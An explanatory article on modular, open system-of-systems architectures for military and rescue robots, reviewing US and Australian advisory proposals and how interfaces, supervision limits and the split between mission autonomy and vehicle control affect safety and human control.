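# Modular system-of-systems architectures for military robots and their safety

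## What a system of systems is, and why military robots are built in modules

A system of systems is a set of separately run and developed systems that together do what none of them could do alone. The internet is an example, as its thousands of separately owned networks work as a whole because they share a few rules for passing data. Armed forces apply the term to networks of aircraft, ships, sensors and command posts, which increasingly include robots. Such a robot is usually called a robotic and autonomous system (RAS), a machine without a crew that does some of its own sensing, planning or deciding. Armed forces also want each robot to be built from modules, so that they can add a new camera or navigation program without redesigning the rest.

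In a search after a landslide, for example, a fire brigade might bring a drone with a heat camera. An army engineer unit brings a mapping drone from a different maker and a tracked ground robot that carries water and blankets. A regional rescue office runs the control post, a truck where two operators see all three machines on one map. The heat-camera drone finds a warm spot, the mapping drone supplies a route across the debris, and the ground robot drives there. The three machines and the truck are each a constituent system, meaning one member of a system of systems.

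### Two tests and four types

Engineers also call the parts of a laptop systems, so "system of systems" needs a stricter definition than a set of connected systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposed two tests. Operational independence means that each member can still do a useful job for its owner when taken out of the network. Managerial independence means that separate owners buy and maintain the members, and continue to do so after the members join the network.

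The search team passes both tests. It would fail if one agency bought everything under a single contract and, to save money, left out the drones' own navigation computers, so that the drones could fly only on instructions from the truck. The team would then be a single system with four parts. Maier treats air defence the same way. A network of radars, missile batteries and command centres is a system of systems if the parts can and do operate separately, but not if a single owner removes whatever lets them do so. Distance and complexity are irrelevant to the tests, so a system of systems could fit on one ship.

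Maier points out that a system of systems always costs more than a single system designed for the same purpose, because its independent members duplicate one another's abilities. In return, the owners can keep operating in a reduced form when part of the system fails. Designers give air defence networks a series of reduced modes, down to a lone gunner with binoculars. If the search team loses its truck, each drone can still fly a survey for its own unit. This fallback is a large part of the safety case for such networks, and it depends on nobody removing the duplicates to save money.

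Maier also sorted systems of systems into three types, directed, collaborative and virtual, according to who holds authority over them, though he thought the evidence for this finer division was much less clear. US defence engineers later added a fourth type, "acknowledged", for the common situation in which someone manages the whole without owning the parts.

| Type | Who holds authority | Military example | The search team on this pattern |
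|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose; members can work alone but normally follow its orders | Future Combat Systems, the US Army's cancelled family of networked vehicles and robots | One agency owns every machine and commands the search |
| Acknowledged | The whole has its own manager, goals and money; members keep their owners, budgets and upgrade plans | The US Ballistic Missile Defense System | The rescue office plans the search; the brigade and the army unit decide what software their machines run |
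| Collaborative | Members agree on a purpose, and nobody can compel them | The Pentagon's "communities of interest", groups that agree on how to share data | The owners settle on a message format, and any of them may leave |
| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose | The Global Information Grid, the US military's worldwide collection of networks | Owners and volunteers post findings on a shared map, each for their own reasons |

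Maier warns that builders who mistake a collaborative network for a directed one will have less control than they believe, and will count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that they may not get. For example, the manager of a directed search team can require every machine to obey an order that halts them all at once. In a collaborative team, that order stops only the machines whose owners chose to build it in.

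Maier uses the International Space Station as an example of a project that falls between categories. Separate national agencies developed its components, but the components depended closely on one another in operation. The assembly needed one Russian component to stay in orbit, and the organisation in charge of the whole station had limited influence over that component's delivery. Military networks can be in the same position when one service's robots cannot move without another service's data.

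Real forces are more complicated than the table. Two Australian defence scientists, Chen and Unewisse (2016), argue in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Engineering Challenges of Military Systems-of-Systems* that most theory, including Maier's principles, considers one system of systems at a time, whereas a force contains many that overlap. For example, the army's mapping drone may belong to both the search team and its unit's own survey network, and an update that suits the network can disrupt the team's work. Chen and Unewisse directly blame this complexity for major cost and schedule overruns. Official guidance has also lagged. The Pentagon's guide to engineering systems of systems dates from 2008, and George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide*, which describes a revision begun in 2025, calls the old text largely out of step with current work.

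### Modules and what joins them

A module is a hardware or software part that engineers can replace without redesigning the rest. The heat camera is a module if the brigade can unbolt it and fit another. The program that picks out human shapes in the camera's images is also a module. An interface is the agreed form in which two modules or systems exchange data, power or commands. The camera's interface covers the mount, plug, voltage and image format. Engineers aim for each module to do one coherent job and depend as little as possible on the insides of the others. *Build a Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA)*, a guide from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, calls this "high cohesion, low coupling".

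An interface can be a trade secret or an open standard. An open standard does not depend on a particular vendor or designer, so any competent firm can build to it. A reference architecture also specifies which modules each system in a family has and how they connect. One for search robots might require every machine, whoever makes it, to have a positioning module, a battery monitor and a receiver for stop commands. Middleware is software that carries messages between programs and hides the differences between the computers they run on, so whoever writes the shape-finding program need not know which processor the camera uses.

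These interfaces are a convenience within a single machine, but they are nearly all that can be designed when the machines have different owners, because no central engineer can change the machines' internals. Maier concludes that the interfaces are the architecture of a system of systems. He repeats an old rule of thumb that interfaces offer the greatest leverage, and adds that "the greatest dangers are also at the interfaces."

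How much to standardise is a matter of judgement. Maier uses digital video as an example of a good choice. The MPEG group standardised the format of the compressed stream and the steps for decoding it, but deliberately left the method of compression open so that firms could keep competing on it. The owners in the search team might likewise standardise position reports and stop commands and leave route planning to the makers. But each maker decides alone on anything the standard omits. If the standard doesn't specify what a drone does when the radio link fails, one compliant drone may fly straight home while the other, also compliant, hovers in its path.

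### Autonomy as delegation

The Army Science Board, a group of outside scientific advisers to the US Army, defines autonomy in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems of Systems Architecture* (2017) as the level of independence that humans grant a system to carry out a task within specified boundaries. On this view autonomy is a matter of degree. People hand over particular functions, set limits on each, and can change the limits or take the functions back during a mission. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon panel, used the word in much the same way in 2012, to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

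The British Army's draft approach to robotics and autonomous systems instead defines autonomy as the characteristic of a system that determines its own course of action by making its own decisions. Under this definition, autonomy is a property of the machine. The American wording is more useful for safety because it requires people to specify which function is autonomous and within what limits, and both can be checked.

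A human in the loop must approve each of a machine's actions before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. One machine can have both arrangements at once, along with functions that no person supervises moment by moment. The heat-camera drone corrects its motors many times a second without approval. It picks its own search pattern inside a box on the map while an operator on the loop watches. It waits for approval before descending near people, so the operator is in the loop for that action.

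An operator on the loop can protect people only with enough time to react and a working link to the robot. A ground robot moving at two metres a second travels twenty metres if the operator takes ten seconds to notice a problem and press stop. The British Army nonetheless expects a general shift from machines that soldiers control, to machines they task, to machines they only supervise, with less burden on the soldier at each stage.

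The Army Science Board insists that autonomy is never unbounded or unsupervised. This is better read as a rule for designers than as a description of every machine, because a limit restrains a robot only if part of it measures the right quantity and enforces the limit. In a network, different owners also set the limits. The brigade may forbid its drone to fly below thirty metres while the army unit sets its minimum at fifty, and the operators in the truck have to know both.

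### Why buyers want modules

Vehicles last for decades, but the software that recognises objects or plans routes changes within months. According to the Army Science Board, military purchasing takes so long that new vehicles often enter service with obsolete electronics, and closed designs then make those electronics hard to upgrade.

The main contractor usually writes all of a robot's code and ties much of it closely to the way that one vehicle moves. The contract typically doesn't require the firm to separate vehicle-specific functions from mission functions, and some of the code may be proprietary. When the army later wants a better shape-finding program, it has to go back to the same contractor, which must write new code, check it, and rerun the old tests on the whole machine to see whether anything else has broken. The board also found that each type of robot tended to come with its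 own control station.

Modules with open interfaces are meant to break this hold. The brigade could buy its shape-finder from a university spin-off and slot it in. In the United States, building systems from modules joined by published interfaces is defence policy and is now written into law. The policy is called the modular open systems approach (MOSA).

Enthusiasm for modular design is stronger than the evidence that its benefits outweigh its costs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a January 2025 review by Congress's audit office, found that 14 of 20 programmes reported using the approach to at least some extent, while others cited added cost and time. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon develop a process for analysing the costs and benefits, and it agreed.

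Safety was never the main motive for building in modules. The Pentagon's list of benefits, which MITRE reproduces in its guide, consists of competition, newer technology, innovation, lower cost and better interoperability. MITRE does say elsewhere in the guide that loosely coupled systems are more robust, but that depends on the coupling really being loose. The contractor's slow retest of the whole machine was useful because it might reveal that the new shape-finder takes so much computing time that collision avoidance runs late. A buyer who skips that retest is relying on the interface to contain the effects of the change.

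### Inside one robot and between robots

How far that trust is justified depends on whether the interface is inside a platform or between platforms. The legal definition of MOSA, as MITRE quotes it, covers both, but what can go wrong differs a good deal between them.

Inside one robot, engineers can sometimes prove that a change stays local. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2022), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, studied controllers that choose each action from the current input alone. They define a module as a group of steps that presents the same fixed interface to every step outside it, and prove that altering a module affects the rest of the controller no more than altering a single action does. An engineer who has already verified the whole controller can therefore swap a module and check only the replacement. Biggar and colleagues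 demonstrate this on the controller of a solar-powered drone.

The proof requires the controller to be memoryless and the engineer to have a model of what each action does. Biggar and colleagues set aside actions that run in parallel because they raise questions that are too complex. The proof therefore does not cover a team of robots, whose members act in parallel, keep records, receive messages late and change their software on different days. It also does not cover physical side effects inside the robot, such as a heavier camera that shifts the drone's balance while every data format stays the same.

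A team of robots can fail even when every robot in it works correctly. Suppose the heat-camera drone reports its height above sea level and the mapping drone reports its height above the ground. If both fly 40 metres above a hillside that is 300 metres above sea level, the first reports 340 and the second reports 40. A planning program that treats these as the same measurement calculates that the drones are 300 metres apart vertically, although they are at the same height. Neither maker would find this problem by testing its own product, and if the team is of the acknowledged type, the rescue office that might notice it has no authority to change either drone's software. Engineers call the result emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole network that no single member shows or was designed to show.

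Separate machines isolate faults better than modules in a shared body do. A faulty module inside a drone draws on the same battery as the other modules and may run on the same computer, so it can bring down the whole drone. If the ground robot misbehaves, the operators can drop it from the search and the drones can keep flying. This advantage shrinks when both drone makers buy the same positioning module, because an error in it affects both aircraft. A single fault that disables several supposedly separate systems at once is called a common-cause failure. A successful open standard makes such failures more likely because it encourages everyone to buy the best part on the market.

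So a boundary that lets an army replace a part cheaply may also determine who can test that part, who can stop it and what else fails with it. The question for any of these designs is how the way it divides the work affects human control and safety.

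## What defence advisory bodies have proposed

Since 2012, several advisory panels and research institutes have urged armed forces to build robots from modules with open interfaces. They agree on much of the engineering but differ over who should own the software, how much to standardise and how quickly to change it. Those choices affect who can check or stop a robot.

The Army Science Board's 2016 study, the source of the definition of autonomy given earlier, is the one that aimed to design for the network as well as the single robot.

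### How the Army study worked

Eric Fanning, then acting secretary of the US Army, called for an Army Science Board study of robotic systems-of-systems architecture in a memo of 4 January 2016, according to Inside Defense's trade news report *ASB terms of reference for robotic systems-of-systems architecture study* (2016). The general in charge of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command sponsored the study. The board's tasks were to define the benefits of robotic and autonomous systems, find the architecture that would make them most useful, and identify promising ways for people and machines to work together.

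The Department of the Army's *Army Science Board Request for Information on Robotic and Autonomous Systems-of-Systems* (2016), a public notice giving industry eleven days to respond, lists factors for the board to weigh in each use: cost, manpower savings, survivability and mission effectiveness. The list is open-ended but does not include the safety of bystanders or other friendly systems. The Army also asked firms to describe their robots' on-board computing, current autonomous functions and plans to add more, but not how their products fail.

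The study team interviewed offices across the Army, Navy, Air Force and Pentagon, read earlier studies, and soon decided that it first had to explain why the Army should want more robots. There were too many possible uses to evaluate one by one, so the team sketched uses in six broad areas of Army work, from intelligence to supply. It then designed two machines in more detail, an armed ground vehicle that soldiers would drive remotely and a small, cheap drone with interchangeable payloads for use against air defences. Both relied on mature technology and could start with limited autonomy. The team used these designs to work out what each machine might later do autonomously and what its architecture would have to allow.

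The most useful part of this exercise for safety is its account of how connections multiply. The ground vehicle would at first exchange data only with its supervisor, and later with other vehicles and a wider network. The drones would at first share their positions to keep a safe distance apart, and later share enough to rearrange their formation when one dropped out. Five robots that each report to one control truck need five links. If every pair of robots also exchanges data, there are ten more links, and at each of these two makers may interpret the same message differently.

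The board unanimously adopted the findings at a public session on 28 July 2016, and the report came out in January 2017. The board only advises the Army, so the vote was not binding. The findings rest on interviews, earlier reports and paper designs, so they are expert judgement about what should work.

### Seven requirements for the architecture

The Army Science Board lists seven capabilities that a robot's architecture should provide. The first is interoperability, meaning that the robot can keep working with outside systems as they change. The second is a modular open design, which lets the Army replace electronics and decision software during a vehicle's long life. The board notes that troops often first use a system 10 to 15 years after the programme fixes its technology. The third is dynamic autonomy, the ability to move functions between person and machine during a mission.

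The fourth requirement is assured communications, where the board sees two opposing trends. A robot under loose supervision can send short, occasional messages, which are harder for an adversary to intercept. A robot that works as a partner to soldiers may need almost constant contact, so that both have the same picture of events. Less frequent contact weakens human control, because a drone that flies at ten metres a second and reports once a minute can travel 600 metres before its operator learns that something has gone wrong.

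Cyber security comes fifth. The board wants robots to respond to intrusions in real time, with a human on the loop, because people react too slowly to approve each response. It suggests elsewhere that a robot might shut down and restart its operating system, or return to a preset location. The right response depends on what the robot is doing at the time, since a restart that is reasonable for a parked vehicle would be dangerous for a drone above a crowd.

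The sixth requirement is scalability, in anticipation of a change from one or more operators per robot to one person directing many. The seventh is transparency. The robot should disclose what it perceives, its condition and the reasons for its decisions, so that it and its human partners share a view of the situation. This would help an operator more than anything else on the list, but it is hard to turn into an interface standard because reasons for decisions have no agreed form comparable to the number and unit used for battery charge. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) warns that some algorithms reach decisions by a very different path from a human's. A robot could therefore report that path accurately without helping its operator understand the decision.

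According to the Army board, the interfaces between systems and the modular open architecture make all seven capabilities possible. However, an open interface can only carry an explanation to the operator; some module still has to produce it. None of the seven requires designers to keep a fault inside the module or system where it began, so a contractor could satisfy every item without providing this containment. The board may have taken containment for granted, since it calls its list only "some of the key capabilities".

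### Eight outside entities and one programme manager

The board then identifies eight kinds of outside entity that a robot may interact with. The table applies them to the ground robot in the landslide search described earlier.

| Outside entity | What passes between it and the robot | In the landslide search |
|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | What the robot senses and sometimes moves | Debris, weather and people on foot |
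| Off-board systems | Positions and sensor data from elsewhere | Navigation satellites |
| Other robots | Positions, plans and shared tasks | The fire brigade's heat-camera drone |
| The cloud | Stored data | A map database |
| Users of the robot's data | Images and measurements | Geologists who judge whether the slope will slip again |
| Higher command | Reports on the robot's condition | The head of the rescue office |
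| Main operator | Commands and status | An operator in the truck |
| Secondary operators | Commands or requests from other people who work with the robot | A firefighter who walks beside it |

The executive summary of the same study lists only seven entities and leaves out the secondary operators. They should be included, because when two people can command one robot, its designers must decide in advance whose command prevails. For example, the operator in the truck might send the robot forward while the firefighter presses stop.

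In US defence purchasing, a programme manager runs the budget, contract and schedule for a particular product. The Army board points out that a robot's manager will control the robot but generally not the outside entities, which will also keep changing. This is Maier's managerial independence from the perspective of one member system. The manager of the army's ground robot can pay for a better navigation program, but can't make the fire brigade delay an update to its drone and has no say over the map database. There may be nobody above the manager who is responsible for the whole network.

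The board proposed a single set of standards for all the services. It wanted this set to emerge from several separate US efforts already under way, including the Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE) and VICTORY, a scheme for linking the electronics in vehicles. The manager could then rely on the format of a message without controlling its sender. But the manager could not tell from the format whether the sender's software had changed or whether a correctly formatted position was wrong.

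The board also describes the robot's interactions as almost exclusively exchanges of information, except for robots that physically alter their surroundings. That description suits the design of radios and message formats, but it is too narrow for safety. Two drones can collide without exchanging a message, and a ground robot that stops when it detects a fault, as designed, can block the only track out of the search area.

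### Opening the software in four steps

The board proposes first dividing the software by function, to address the problem of a single contractor whose code mixes everything together. Vehicle control software is fast and specific to the vehicle, and it keeps the machine stable and moving as commanded. Slower software, which the board calls cognitive functions and engineers also call mission autonomy, determines where the machine goes and what it does there.

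The next step is to put the cognitive functions on middleware, behind published interfaces. A route planner then sends a request in the agreed form, such as a heading and a speed, and the vehicle control software converts this into motor commands.

The third step deals with the delay middleware adds when it passes messages on. Suppose a drone corrects its motors 400 times a second, or once every 2.5 milliseconds. If middleware delays each message by 5 milliseconds, every correction arrives two steps late and the drone may become unstable. The same delay makes almost no difference to a planner that picks a new route once a second. The board therefore allows a hybrid design for high-performance robots. The cognitive functions stay open and run on the middleware, while the fast control loops may stay closed, and even proprietary, on a separate connection with very little delay.

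Once that division is in place, the Army can take the fourth step, which is to insert the best available module from any developer, repeatedly over the robot's life. The board extends the idea to hardware because some functions will come on their own circuit boards. A US Air Force standard for uncrewed aircraft later put much of this idea into practice.

The hybrid design has a safety advantage because the firm that understands how the vehicle moves remains responsible for the code that moves it, and a newcomer's module can only send requests. But a valid request can still be dangerous. A faulty planner might request an ordinary descent at an ordinary speed towards an occupied roof, and the control software would keep the drone stable all the way down. The board's written proposal does not require the closed side to check requests against a safety limit. Closed code also makes it harder for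 outside testers to find out how that side would handle a bad request.

The board hopes to spare the Army from testing each upgrade together with the main contractor's proprietary software. The 2016 Defense Science Board study similarly recommends software that engineers can upgrade in increments "without full system regression testing", which is the retest of the whole machine described earlier. The same study notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons recommends automated regression tests, while conceding that complete tests are difficult for systems that learn. The two positions are compatible if a buyer retests everything a change could affect and nothing else. To do that, the buyer has to know in advance how far the effects can spread, which is often uncertain in a network of separately owned machines.

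### The Army board's two recommendations

The Army Science Board recommended that the Army's chief of staff order a "campaign of learning", a programme of simulations, prototypes, experiments and limited use by troops. The same order would start design work on the two concept machines, set up a committee to write requirements, and name one central advocate for robots. The board made these recommendations because it had concluded that the Army was adopting robots too slowly, which it blamed on scattered authority, reluctance within existing programmes to give up money, and a lack of trust among leaders.

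The second recommendation was for the Army's head of acquisition to work with the other services on a modular open architecture that would accept decision software from independent developers. That office was also to build a detailed simulator for use throughout a robot's life, from early design to operator training.

The simulator is the stronger of these measures for safety because the board wants it to represent the robot among the other systems it will encounter, which could expose a harmful combination before anyone tries it in the field. But simulating the search team accurately requires an accurate model of the fire brigade's drone, including its latest software, and the Army can't compel the brigade or its supplier to provide one. Without it, the engineers have to approximate the part of the network they know least about.

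### Where other bodies agree and differ

Before the Army board proposed separating decisions from the vehicle, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that each US service buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle it runs on. The government would own the software, publish its interfaces and supply it to the vehicle's maker. If a service bought the two together, it should at least obtain full ownership of the autonomy software, including the source code. The panel also asked each service to start one open software project, preferably on a vehicle already in use.

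The Army board, by contrast, emphasises openness to any developer and says much less about ownership. The difference matters considerably for safety, because a published interface lets an army replace a module it distrusts, while the source code lets its engineers, or an independent tester they hire, look for the fault. A government that owns the code also takes on more of the work and needs staff who can do it, so the 2012 panel recommended hiring and keeping more software and AI specialists.

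That panel also wanted the Pentagon to abandon numbered "levels of autonomy". Since one robot can combine several kinds of supervision, a single number for the whole machine misleads its designers. In place of levels, the panel proposed that designers examine each system from three angles:

- The first is the chain of command. Software may help a vehicle's operator, a team leader or a mission commander, and a change for one of them affects how all three coordinate.
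- The second is the course of the mission, because the best division of work between person and machine during a routine flight may be wrong once the weather turns.
- The third is a set of trade-offs that designers often make without noticing.

One of these trade-offs is between performing best in expected conditions and being resilient in unexpected ones. For example, a planner tuned to find the shortest route in clear weather may fail when fog hides its landmarks. Another is between central control and distributed control, which can require a lot of coordination. The panel warned that greater autonomy in one part of a system can harm the performance of the whole, and that it had already produced new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire. It also reported that no uncrewed autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it was fielded, because the wars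 in Iraq and Afghanistan had created urgent demand.

RAND, an American research institute, was more cautious about a common design. In *Designing Unmanned Systems with Greater Autonomy*, Gonzales and Harting (2014) proposed a partially open architecture, with a reference model into which developers of uncrewed aircraft could insert new autonomy modules. They judged a common architecture for air, land and sea too difficult in the near term because the machines differ so much in function and design. Each programme had also built its own custom architecture, so developing a joint one by the usual methods would add to the cost of existing efforts. Programmes also kept their design documents in incompatible software, which made them hard to share. They recommended developing a common vocabulary for aircraft in stages, and doing more research on software designs before any decision to link the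 architectures.

The Army board and RAND disagree less than the board's wish for one set of standards across the services suggests. The board wanted common interfaces, but its hybrid design also leaves part of each robot closed. RAND's caution is still useful because a common format does not guarantee a common result. For example, a "stop" command may make one machine hover and another switch off its motors.

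By 2016 the Defense Science Board was advising developers to settle the main functional divisions early, with a core that changes slowly and outer modules that change quickly. It also advised them to decide early how people and software would share the work, while leaving room for each one's share to change. The panel recommended red teaming at every stage from first concept to use in the field, with an independent group attacking the design as an adversary would. It observed that every new capability brings a new vulnerability. The 2012 panel had said it lacked the resources to examine cyber security thoroughly.

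Outside the United States, the argument has shifted towards speed. In *Aligning for advantage*, a paper for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, Davis (2025) argues that Australia should buy many cheap autonomous systems and update them constantly, which open, modular designs make possible. Davis describes changing hardware within days or weeks and software within hours, with lessons from operational use going straight back into production. Davis accepts that legal and ethical duties are unavoidable and notes that Australian policy keeps humans "on the loop", but also argues that attention to these duties, together with caution about technology, slows large-scale purchases of such systems.

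A rapid update cycle can improve safety because engineers can correct a dangerous fault in hours instead of years. It also leaves less time to find out how a correction affects the other systems. If each of three robots in a search team received one update a week, on different days, the team would run a new combination of software about 156 times a year. Davis does not say how an armed force should recheck the combinations.

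| Body | Proposal for the software | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Government-owned autonomy software, separate from the vehicle | Explicit choices about what people and software each do, and new test methods |
| Gonzales and Harting, 2014 | A partially open reference model for uncrewed aircraft | More research before linking different architectures |
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | A slow-changing core with quickly replaceable modules | Red teaming, modelling and simulation throughout the system's life |
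| Army Science Board, 2017 | Open decision modules, with closed fast control where necessary | Strict limits at first, which widen as trust grows |
| Davis, 2025 | Open designs that change continuously | Human supervision that meets legal and ethical duties |

All five favour designs that let a buyer change part of a robot without replacing the whole. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because they were not fully independent. The Army board took most of its definitions from the 2016 Defense Science Board study and another US government report, and both the Army study and the 2012 panel list a James or Jim Shields among their co-chairs. The bodies also drew on the same frustration with slow purchasing and proprietary code, and their agreement shows that this frustration was widespread. None of the proposals measured whether modular robots are safer in practice.

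### How far limits and supervision can be trusted

A central claim in the Army Science Board's case is that autonomy always has limits and a supervisor. The 2012 Defense Science Board panel had made almost the same claim, stating that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". Both were responding to a public fear of machines that act on their own will. The claim is a fair answer to that fear, because people write the software, choose the mission and set the boundaries.

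Supervision "at some level" requires little. The Army board counts both tight control and very loose oversight as supervision. It says that some electronic functions must respond within nanoseconds, which rules out a human in the loop. It also says that a commander may lose contact with a robot during an electronic attack and not know its condition. A person who set a limit last month and can't reach the machine today is a supervisor only in a weak sense. In its discussion of trust, the board claims only that autonomy "can and should be supervised".

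The board's limits raise a different problem because they apply to each robot's actions separately. Suppose three robots share a radio link that carries 10 megabits a second, and each owner caps its robot's video at 4 megabits a second. If all three transmit at their caps, they send 12 megabits a second, messages queue, and the operator's command to stop arrives late. The operator loses control for a time even though every robot has stayed within its limit. Someone would have to set a limit for the whole team, which the programme manager of one robot has no power to do.

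Civil aviation had already shown that a system can be dangerous even when each of its parts works properly. According to the 2016 Defense Science Board study, the crew and the flight computer had different goals in many automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s. The pilots might be trying to stay on the approach path while the computer was carrying out a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing. Yet the study predicted that "provably correct emergent behavior" among machines would be available in the near term. That seems optimistic, because the 2022 proof about modular controllers described earlier doesn't cover actions that run in parallel, even within a single robot.

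The Army board says little about hazards of this kind. Its report has 21 pages on possible uses and the two concept machines, five on architecture, and fewer than three on trust and testing together. The board treats failures between systems mainly as a risk that early experiments should reduce, and its findings describe lack of trust as an obstacle to funding. The 2016 Defense Science Board panel is more balanced on trust, and warns that people misuse a system when they trust it too much as well as when they trust it too little.

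The emphasis partly reflects the Army's question, which was about benefits. The board does offer a sensible answer to the safety problem. Robots should begin within strict limits, and engineers should compare their behaviour with simulations, correct what goes wrong and widen the permissions step by step. The board calls this clearing the "trust envelope" and compares it to the way test pilots gradually expand a new aircraft's range of flight. Advanced AI should be used first for signal processing, data analysis and movements that can do no harm, and only later for functions that could injure people. Throughout, people set the limits and can tighten them.

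This cautious order of introduction would catch many faults in a single robot, but it is less protective in a network, where information from one machine can make another move. The program that finds human shapes in the heat camera's images only processes data, but if it mistakes a warm boiler for a survivor, a ground robot may drive across unstable debris to reach it. An assessment that rates the program as harmless because it cannot move anything itself would miss this danger.

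The board also expects what it calls "creeping autonomy", in which new functions arrive as small additions. Its example is a car whose cruise control improves with each software update until the car drives itself. Gradual change gives people time to learn how the machine behaves, but there may never be an obvious moment when someone has to decide whether the old limits are still enough.

Gradual trust also depends on conditions that the owner of one robot can't keep constant. The army unit may spend a year widening its ground robot's permissions, with good reason at every step. If the fire brigade then changes its drone's software, the data the ground robot receives may change even though its code hasn't. By the board's reasoning, someone should then narrow the robot's permissions until new tests show that the pair still works. The board doesn't say who would have the authority to order that,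 or how the army unit would learn that the drone had changed.

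## Separating mission decisions from vehicle control

The Army Science Board's hybrid design, with open decision modules and closed fast control, existed only on paper in 2017. In 2026 the US Air Force flew prototype combat aircraft whose software is divided in much the same way. Separate companies wrote the mission autonomy and the vehicle control software, which the Air Force calls "flight autonomy". One aircraft switched from one company's mission autonomy to another's in the air. Another prototype crashed because of an error in its flight autonomy.

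### One command through a divided robot

Suppose an operator in the landslide search tells the mapping drone to survey the eastern slope. In a well-divided drone, the command leads to these steps:

1. The satellite receiver and motion sensors produce readings. Vehicle control software combines them into an estimate of position, speed and tilt, and passes a copy to mission autonomy.
2. Mission autonomy compares the estimate with the map, the operator's instruction and the battery level, and picks the next point on the route.
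3. Mission autonomy sends a request across the interface: fly due east at eight metres a second, 60 metres above the ground. The request expires after two seconds unless a new one replaces it.
4. Vehicle control software checks that the drone can do this, then calculates the tilt and motor speeds it needs.
5. The drone moves, the sensors measure the result, and vehicle control software goes on correcting the motors many times a second without further requests.
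6. Vehicle control software reports the drone's position, its condition and whether it accepted the request. Mission autonomy uses the report for its next decision and sends a summary to the operator.

If mission autonomy crashes, the drone flies at most 16 metres on an old request before the request expires and vehicle control software switches to an agreed fallback, such as hovering. Without an expiry time, the drone would keep flying east.

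| | Mission autonomy | Vehicle control software |
|---|---|---|
| May | Choose routes and the order of tasks; request a heading, speed or height; ask the operator for a decision | Refuse a request the vehicle cannot carry out; hover or land when requests stop |
| May not | Drive a motor directly; change the limits on tilt, speed or height | Choose a new task; reinterpret the operator's instruction |
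| Has to know | What this vehicle can do, such as how tightly it turns | The vehicle's weight, balance and condition |

Vehicle control software can fly a drone east without information about the mission's purpose. Developers can therefore replace the mission autonomy software without rewriting the control code, but the control code can't detect a bad mission decision.

The division leaves open where a robot should keep its record of the mission. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model makes decisions for a small drone. The aircraft carries only an autopilot and a small computer that relays messages. The autopilot and a server on the ground keep track of the aircraft and the mission, while between turns the model retains only the text of the conversation.

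That drone can fly in two ways. When the model sends one command at a time, it has to order the steps and check that each has finished, which is where it fails most often. In a "managed mission", the model sends the whole flight plan to the server, which monitors it to the end. The flight continues even if the conversation or the network link breaks off. This protects the mission if the model loses track of it, but cutting off the model doesn't stop the drone, so the operator needs a separate way to do that.

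### Why the fast loop needs its own path

The Army board allowed a separate connection for fast control because middleware adds delay. If the mapping drone's control loop runs every 10 milliseconds and middleware adds a 15-millisecond delay, every correction arrives after the next cycle has begun.

The effect on stability depends on how fast the drone wobbles. Engineers express the delay as an angle, counting one complete wobble as 360 degrees:

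lag in degrees = 360 × wobbles per second × delay in seconds

For a loop tuned to correct wobbles of up to ten cycles a second, a 15-millisecond delay produces a lag of 360 × 10 × 0.015, or 54 degrees. Engineers tune such loops to tolerate some added lag. If this drone's margin is 45 degrees, the late corrections will amplify the wobble until the drone loses control. The engineers could retune the loop to correct only wobbles of up to three cycles a second, which would cut the lag to about 16 degrees. The drone would be stable again, but gusts would push it around more.

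The same delay is only 1.5 per cent of the time between mission decisions made once a second. At eight metres a second, the drone travels 12 centimetres during the delay.

Average delay is a poor guide to whether a control loop is safe. Middleware that usually takes two milliseconds may take 15 when a camera floods the network with images, and a few late corrections in a row can destabilize the drone. The fast loop therefore needs a path with a known maximum delay, which most software written for convenience and wide compatibility doesn't provide.

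### The Air Force's two reference architectures

The Air Force's version of this division is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). It serves the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reports that the framework has existed since at least 2024. Smith's *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (2026) reports that the Air Force released it publicly on 28 July 2026 with a companion standard, the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA).

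A-GRA governs the messages between software products and leaves their internal workings to the suppliers. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), a set of slides from the Air Force group responsible for A-GRA, describes it as a "platform agnostic messaging standard". The U.S. Air Force's earlier slides, *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), divide the work between companies. The aircraft's maker supplies the vehicle and its flight autonomy, and a mission autonomy firm supplies the software for tactical and mission-level functions. The maker then installs that software in the aircraft.

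According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a consortium that includes the Air Force developed the standard interfaces, some reference code and a development kit for mission autonomy firms. A program called a test harness checks whether a product exchanges messages correctly. Liu and Noble list among their recent achievements that the harness now keeps pace with revisions to A-GRA, which it used to lag behind. A product that passed an outdated harness could still have misread a message that changed after the harness was last updated.

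AMS GRA covers the equipment a mission uses, such as sensors, processors and their software. It defines hardware and software interfaces so that new sensor software can run on existing computers. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*, a page on the government's site for these standards, compares the arrangement to a smartphone's app store. Its most important safety feature is what the 2025 slides call "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components.

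A shared interface can save engineering work. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, five companies were competing to supply mission autonomy for the programme, and three prototype aircraft had official designations, which makes 15 possible pairings. If each pairing needed its own interface, engineers would have to build 15. With a common standard, each of the eight products has to conform to it only once. But the pairings can still behave differently, because the same request to turn may produce a wide curve in one aircraft and a tight one in another.

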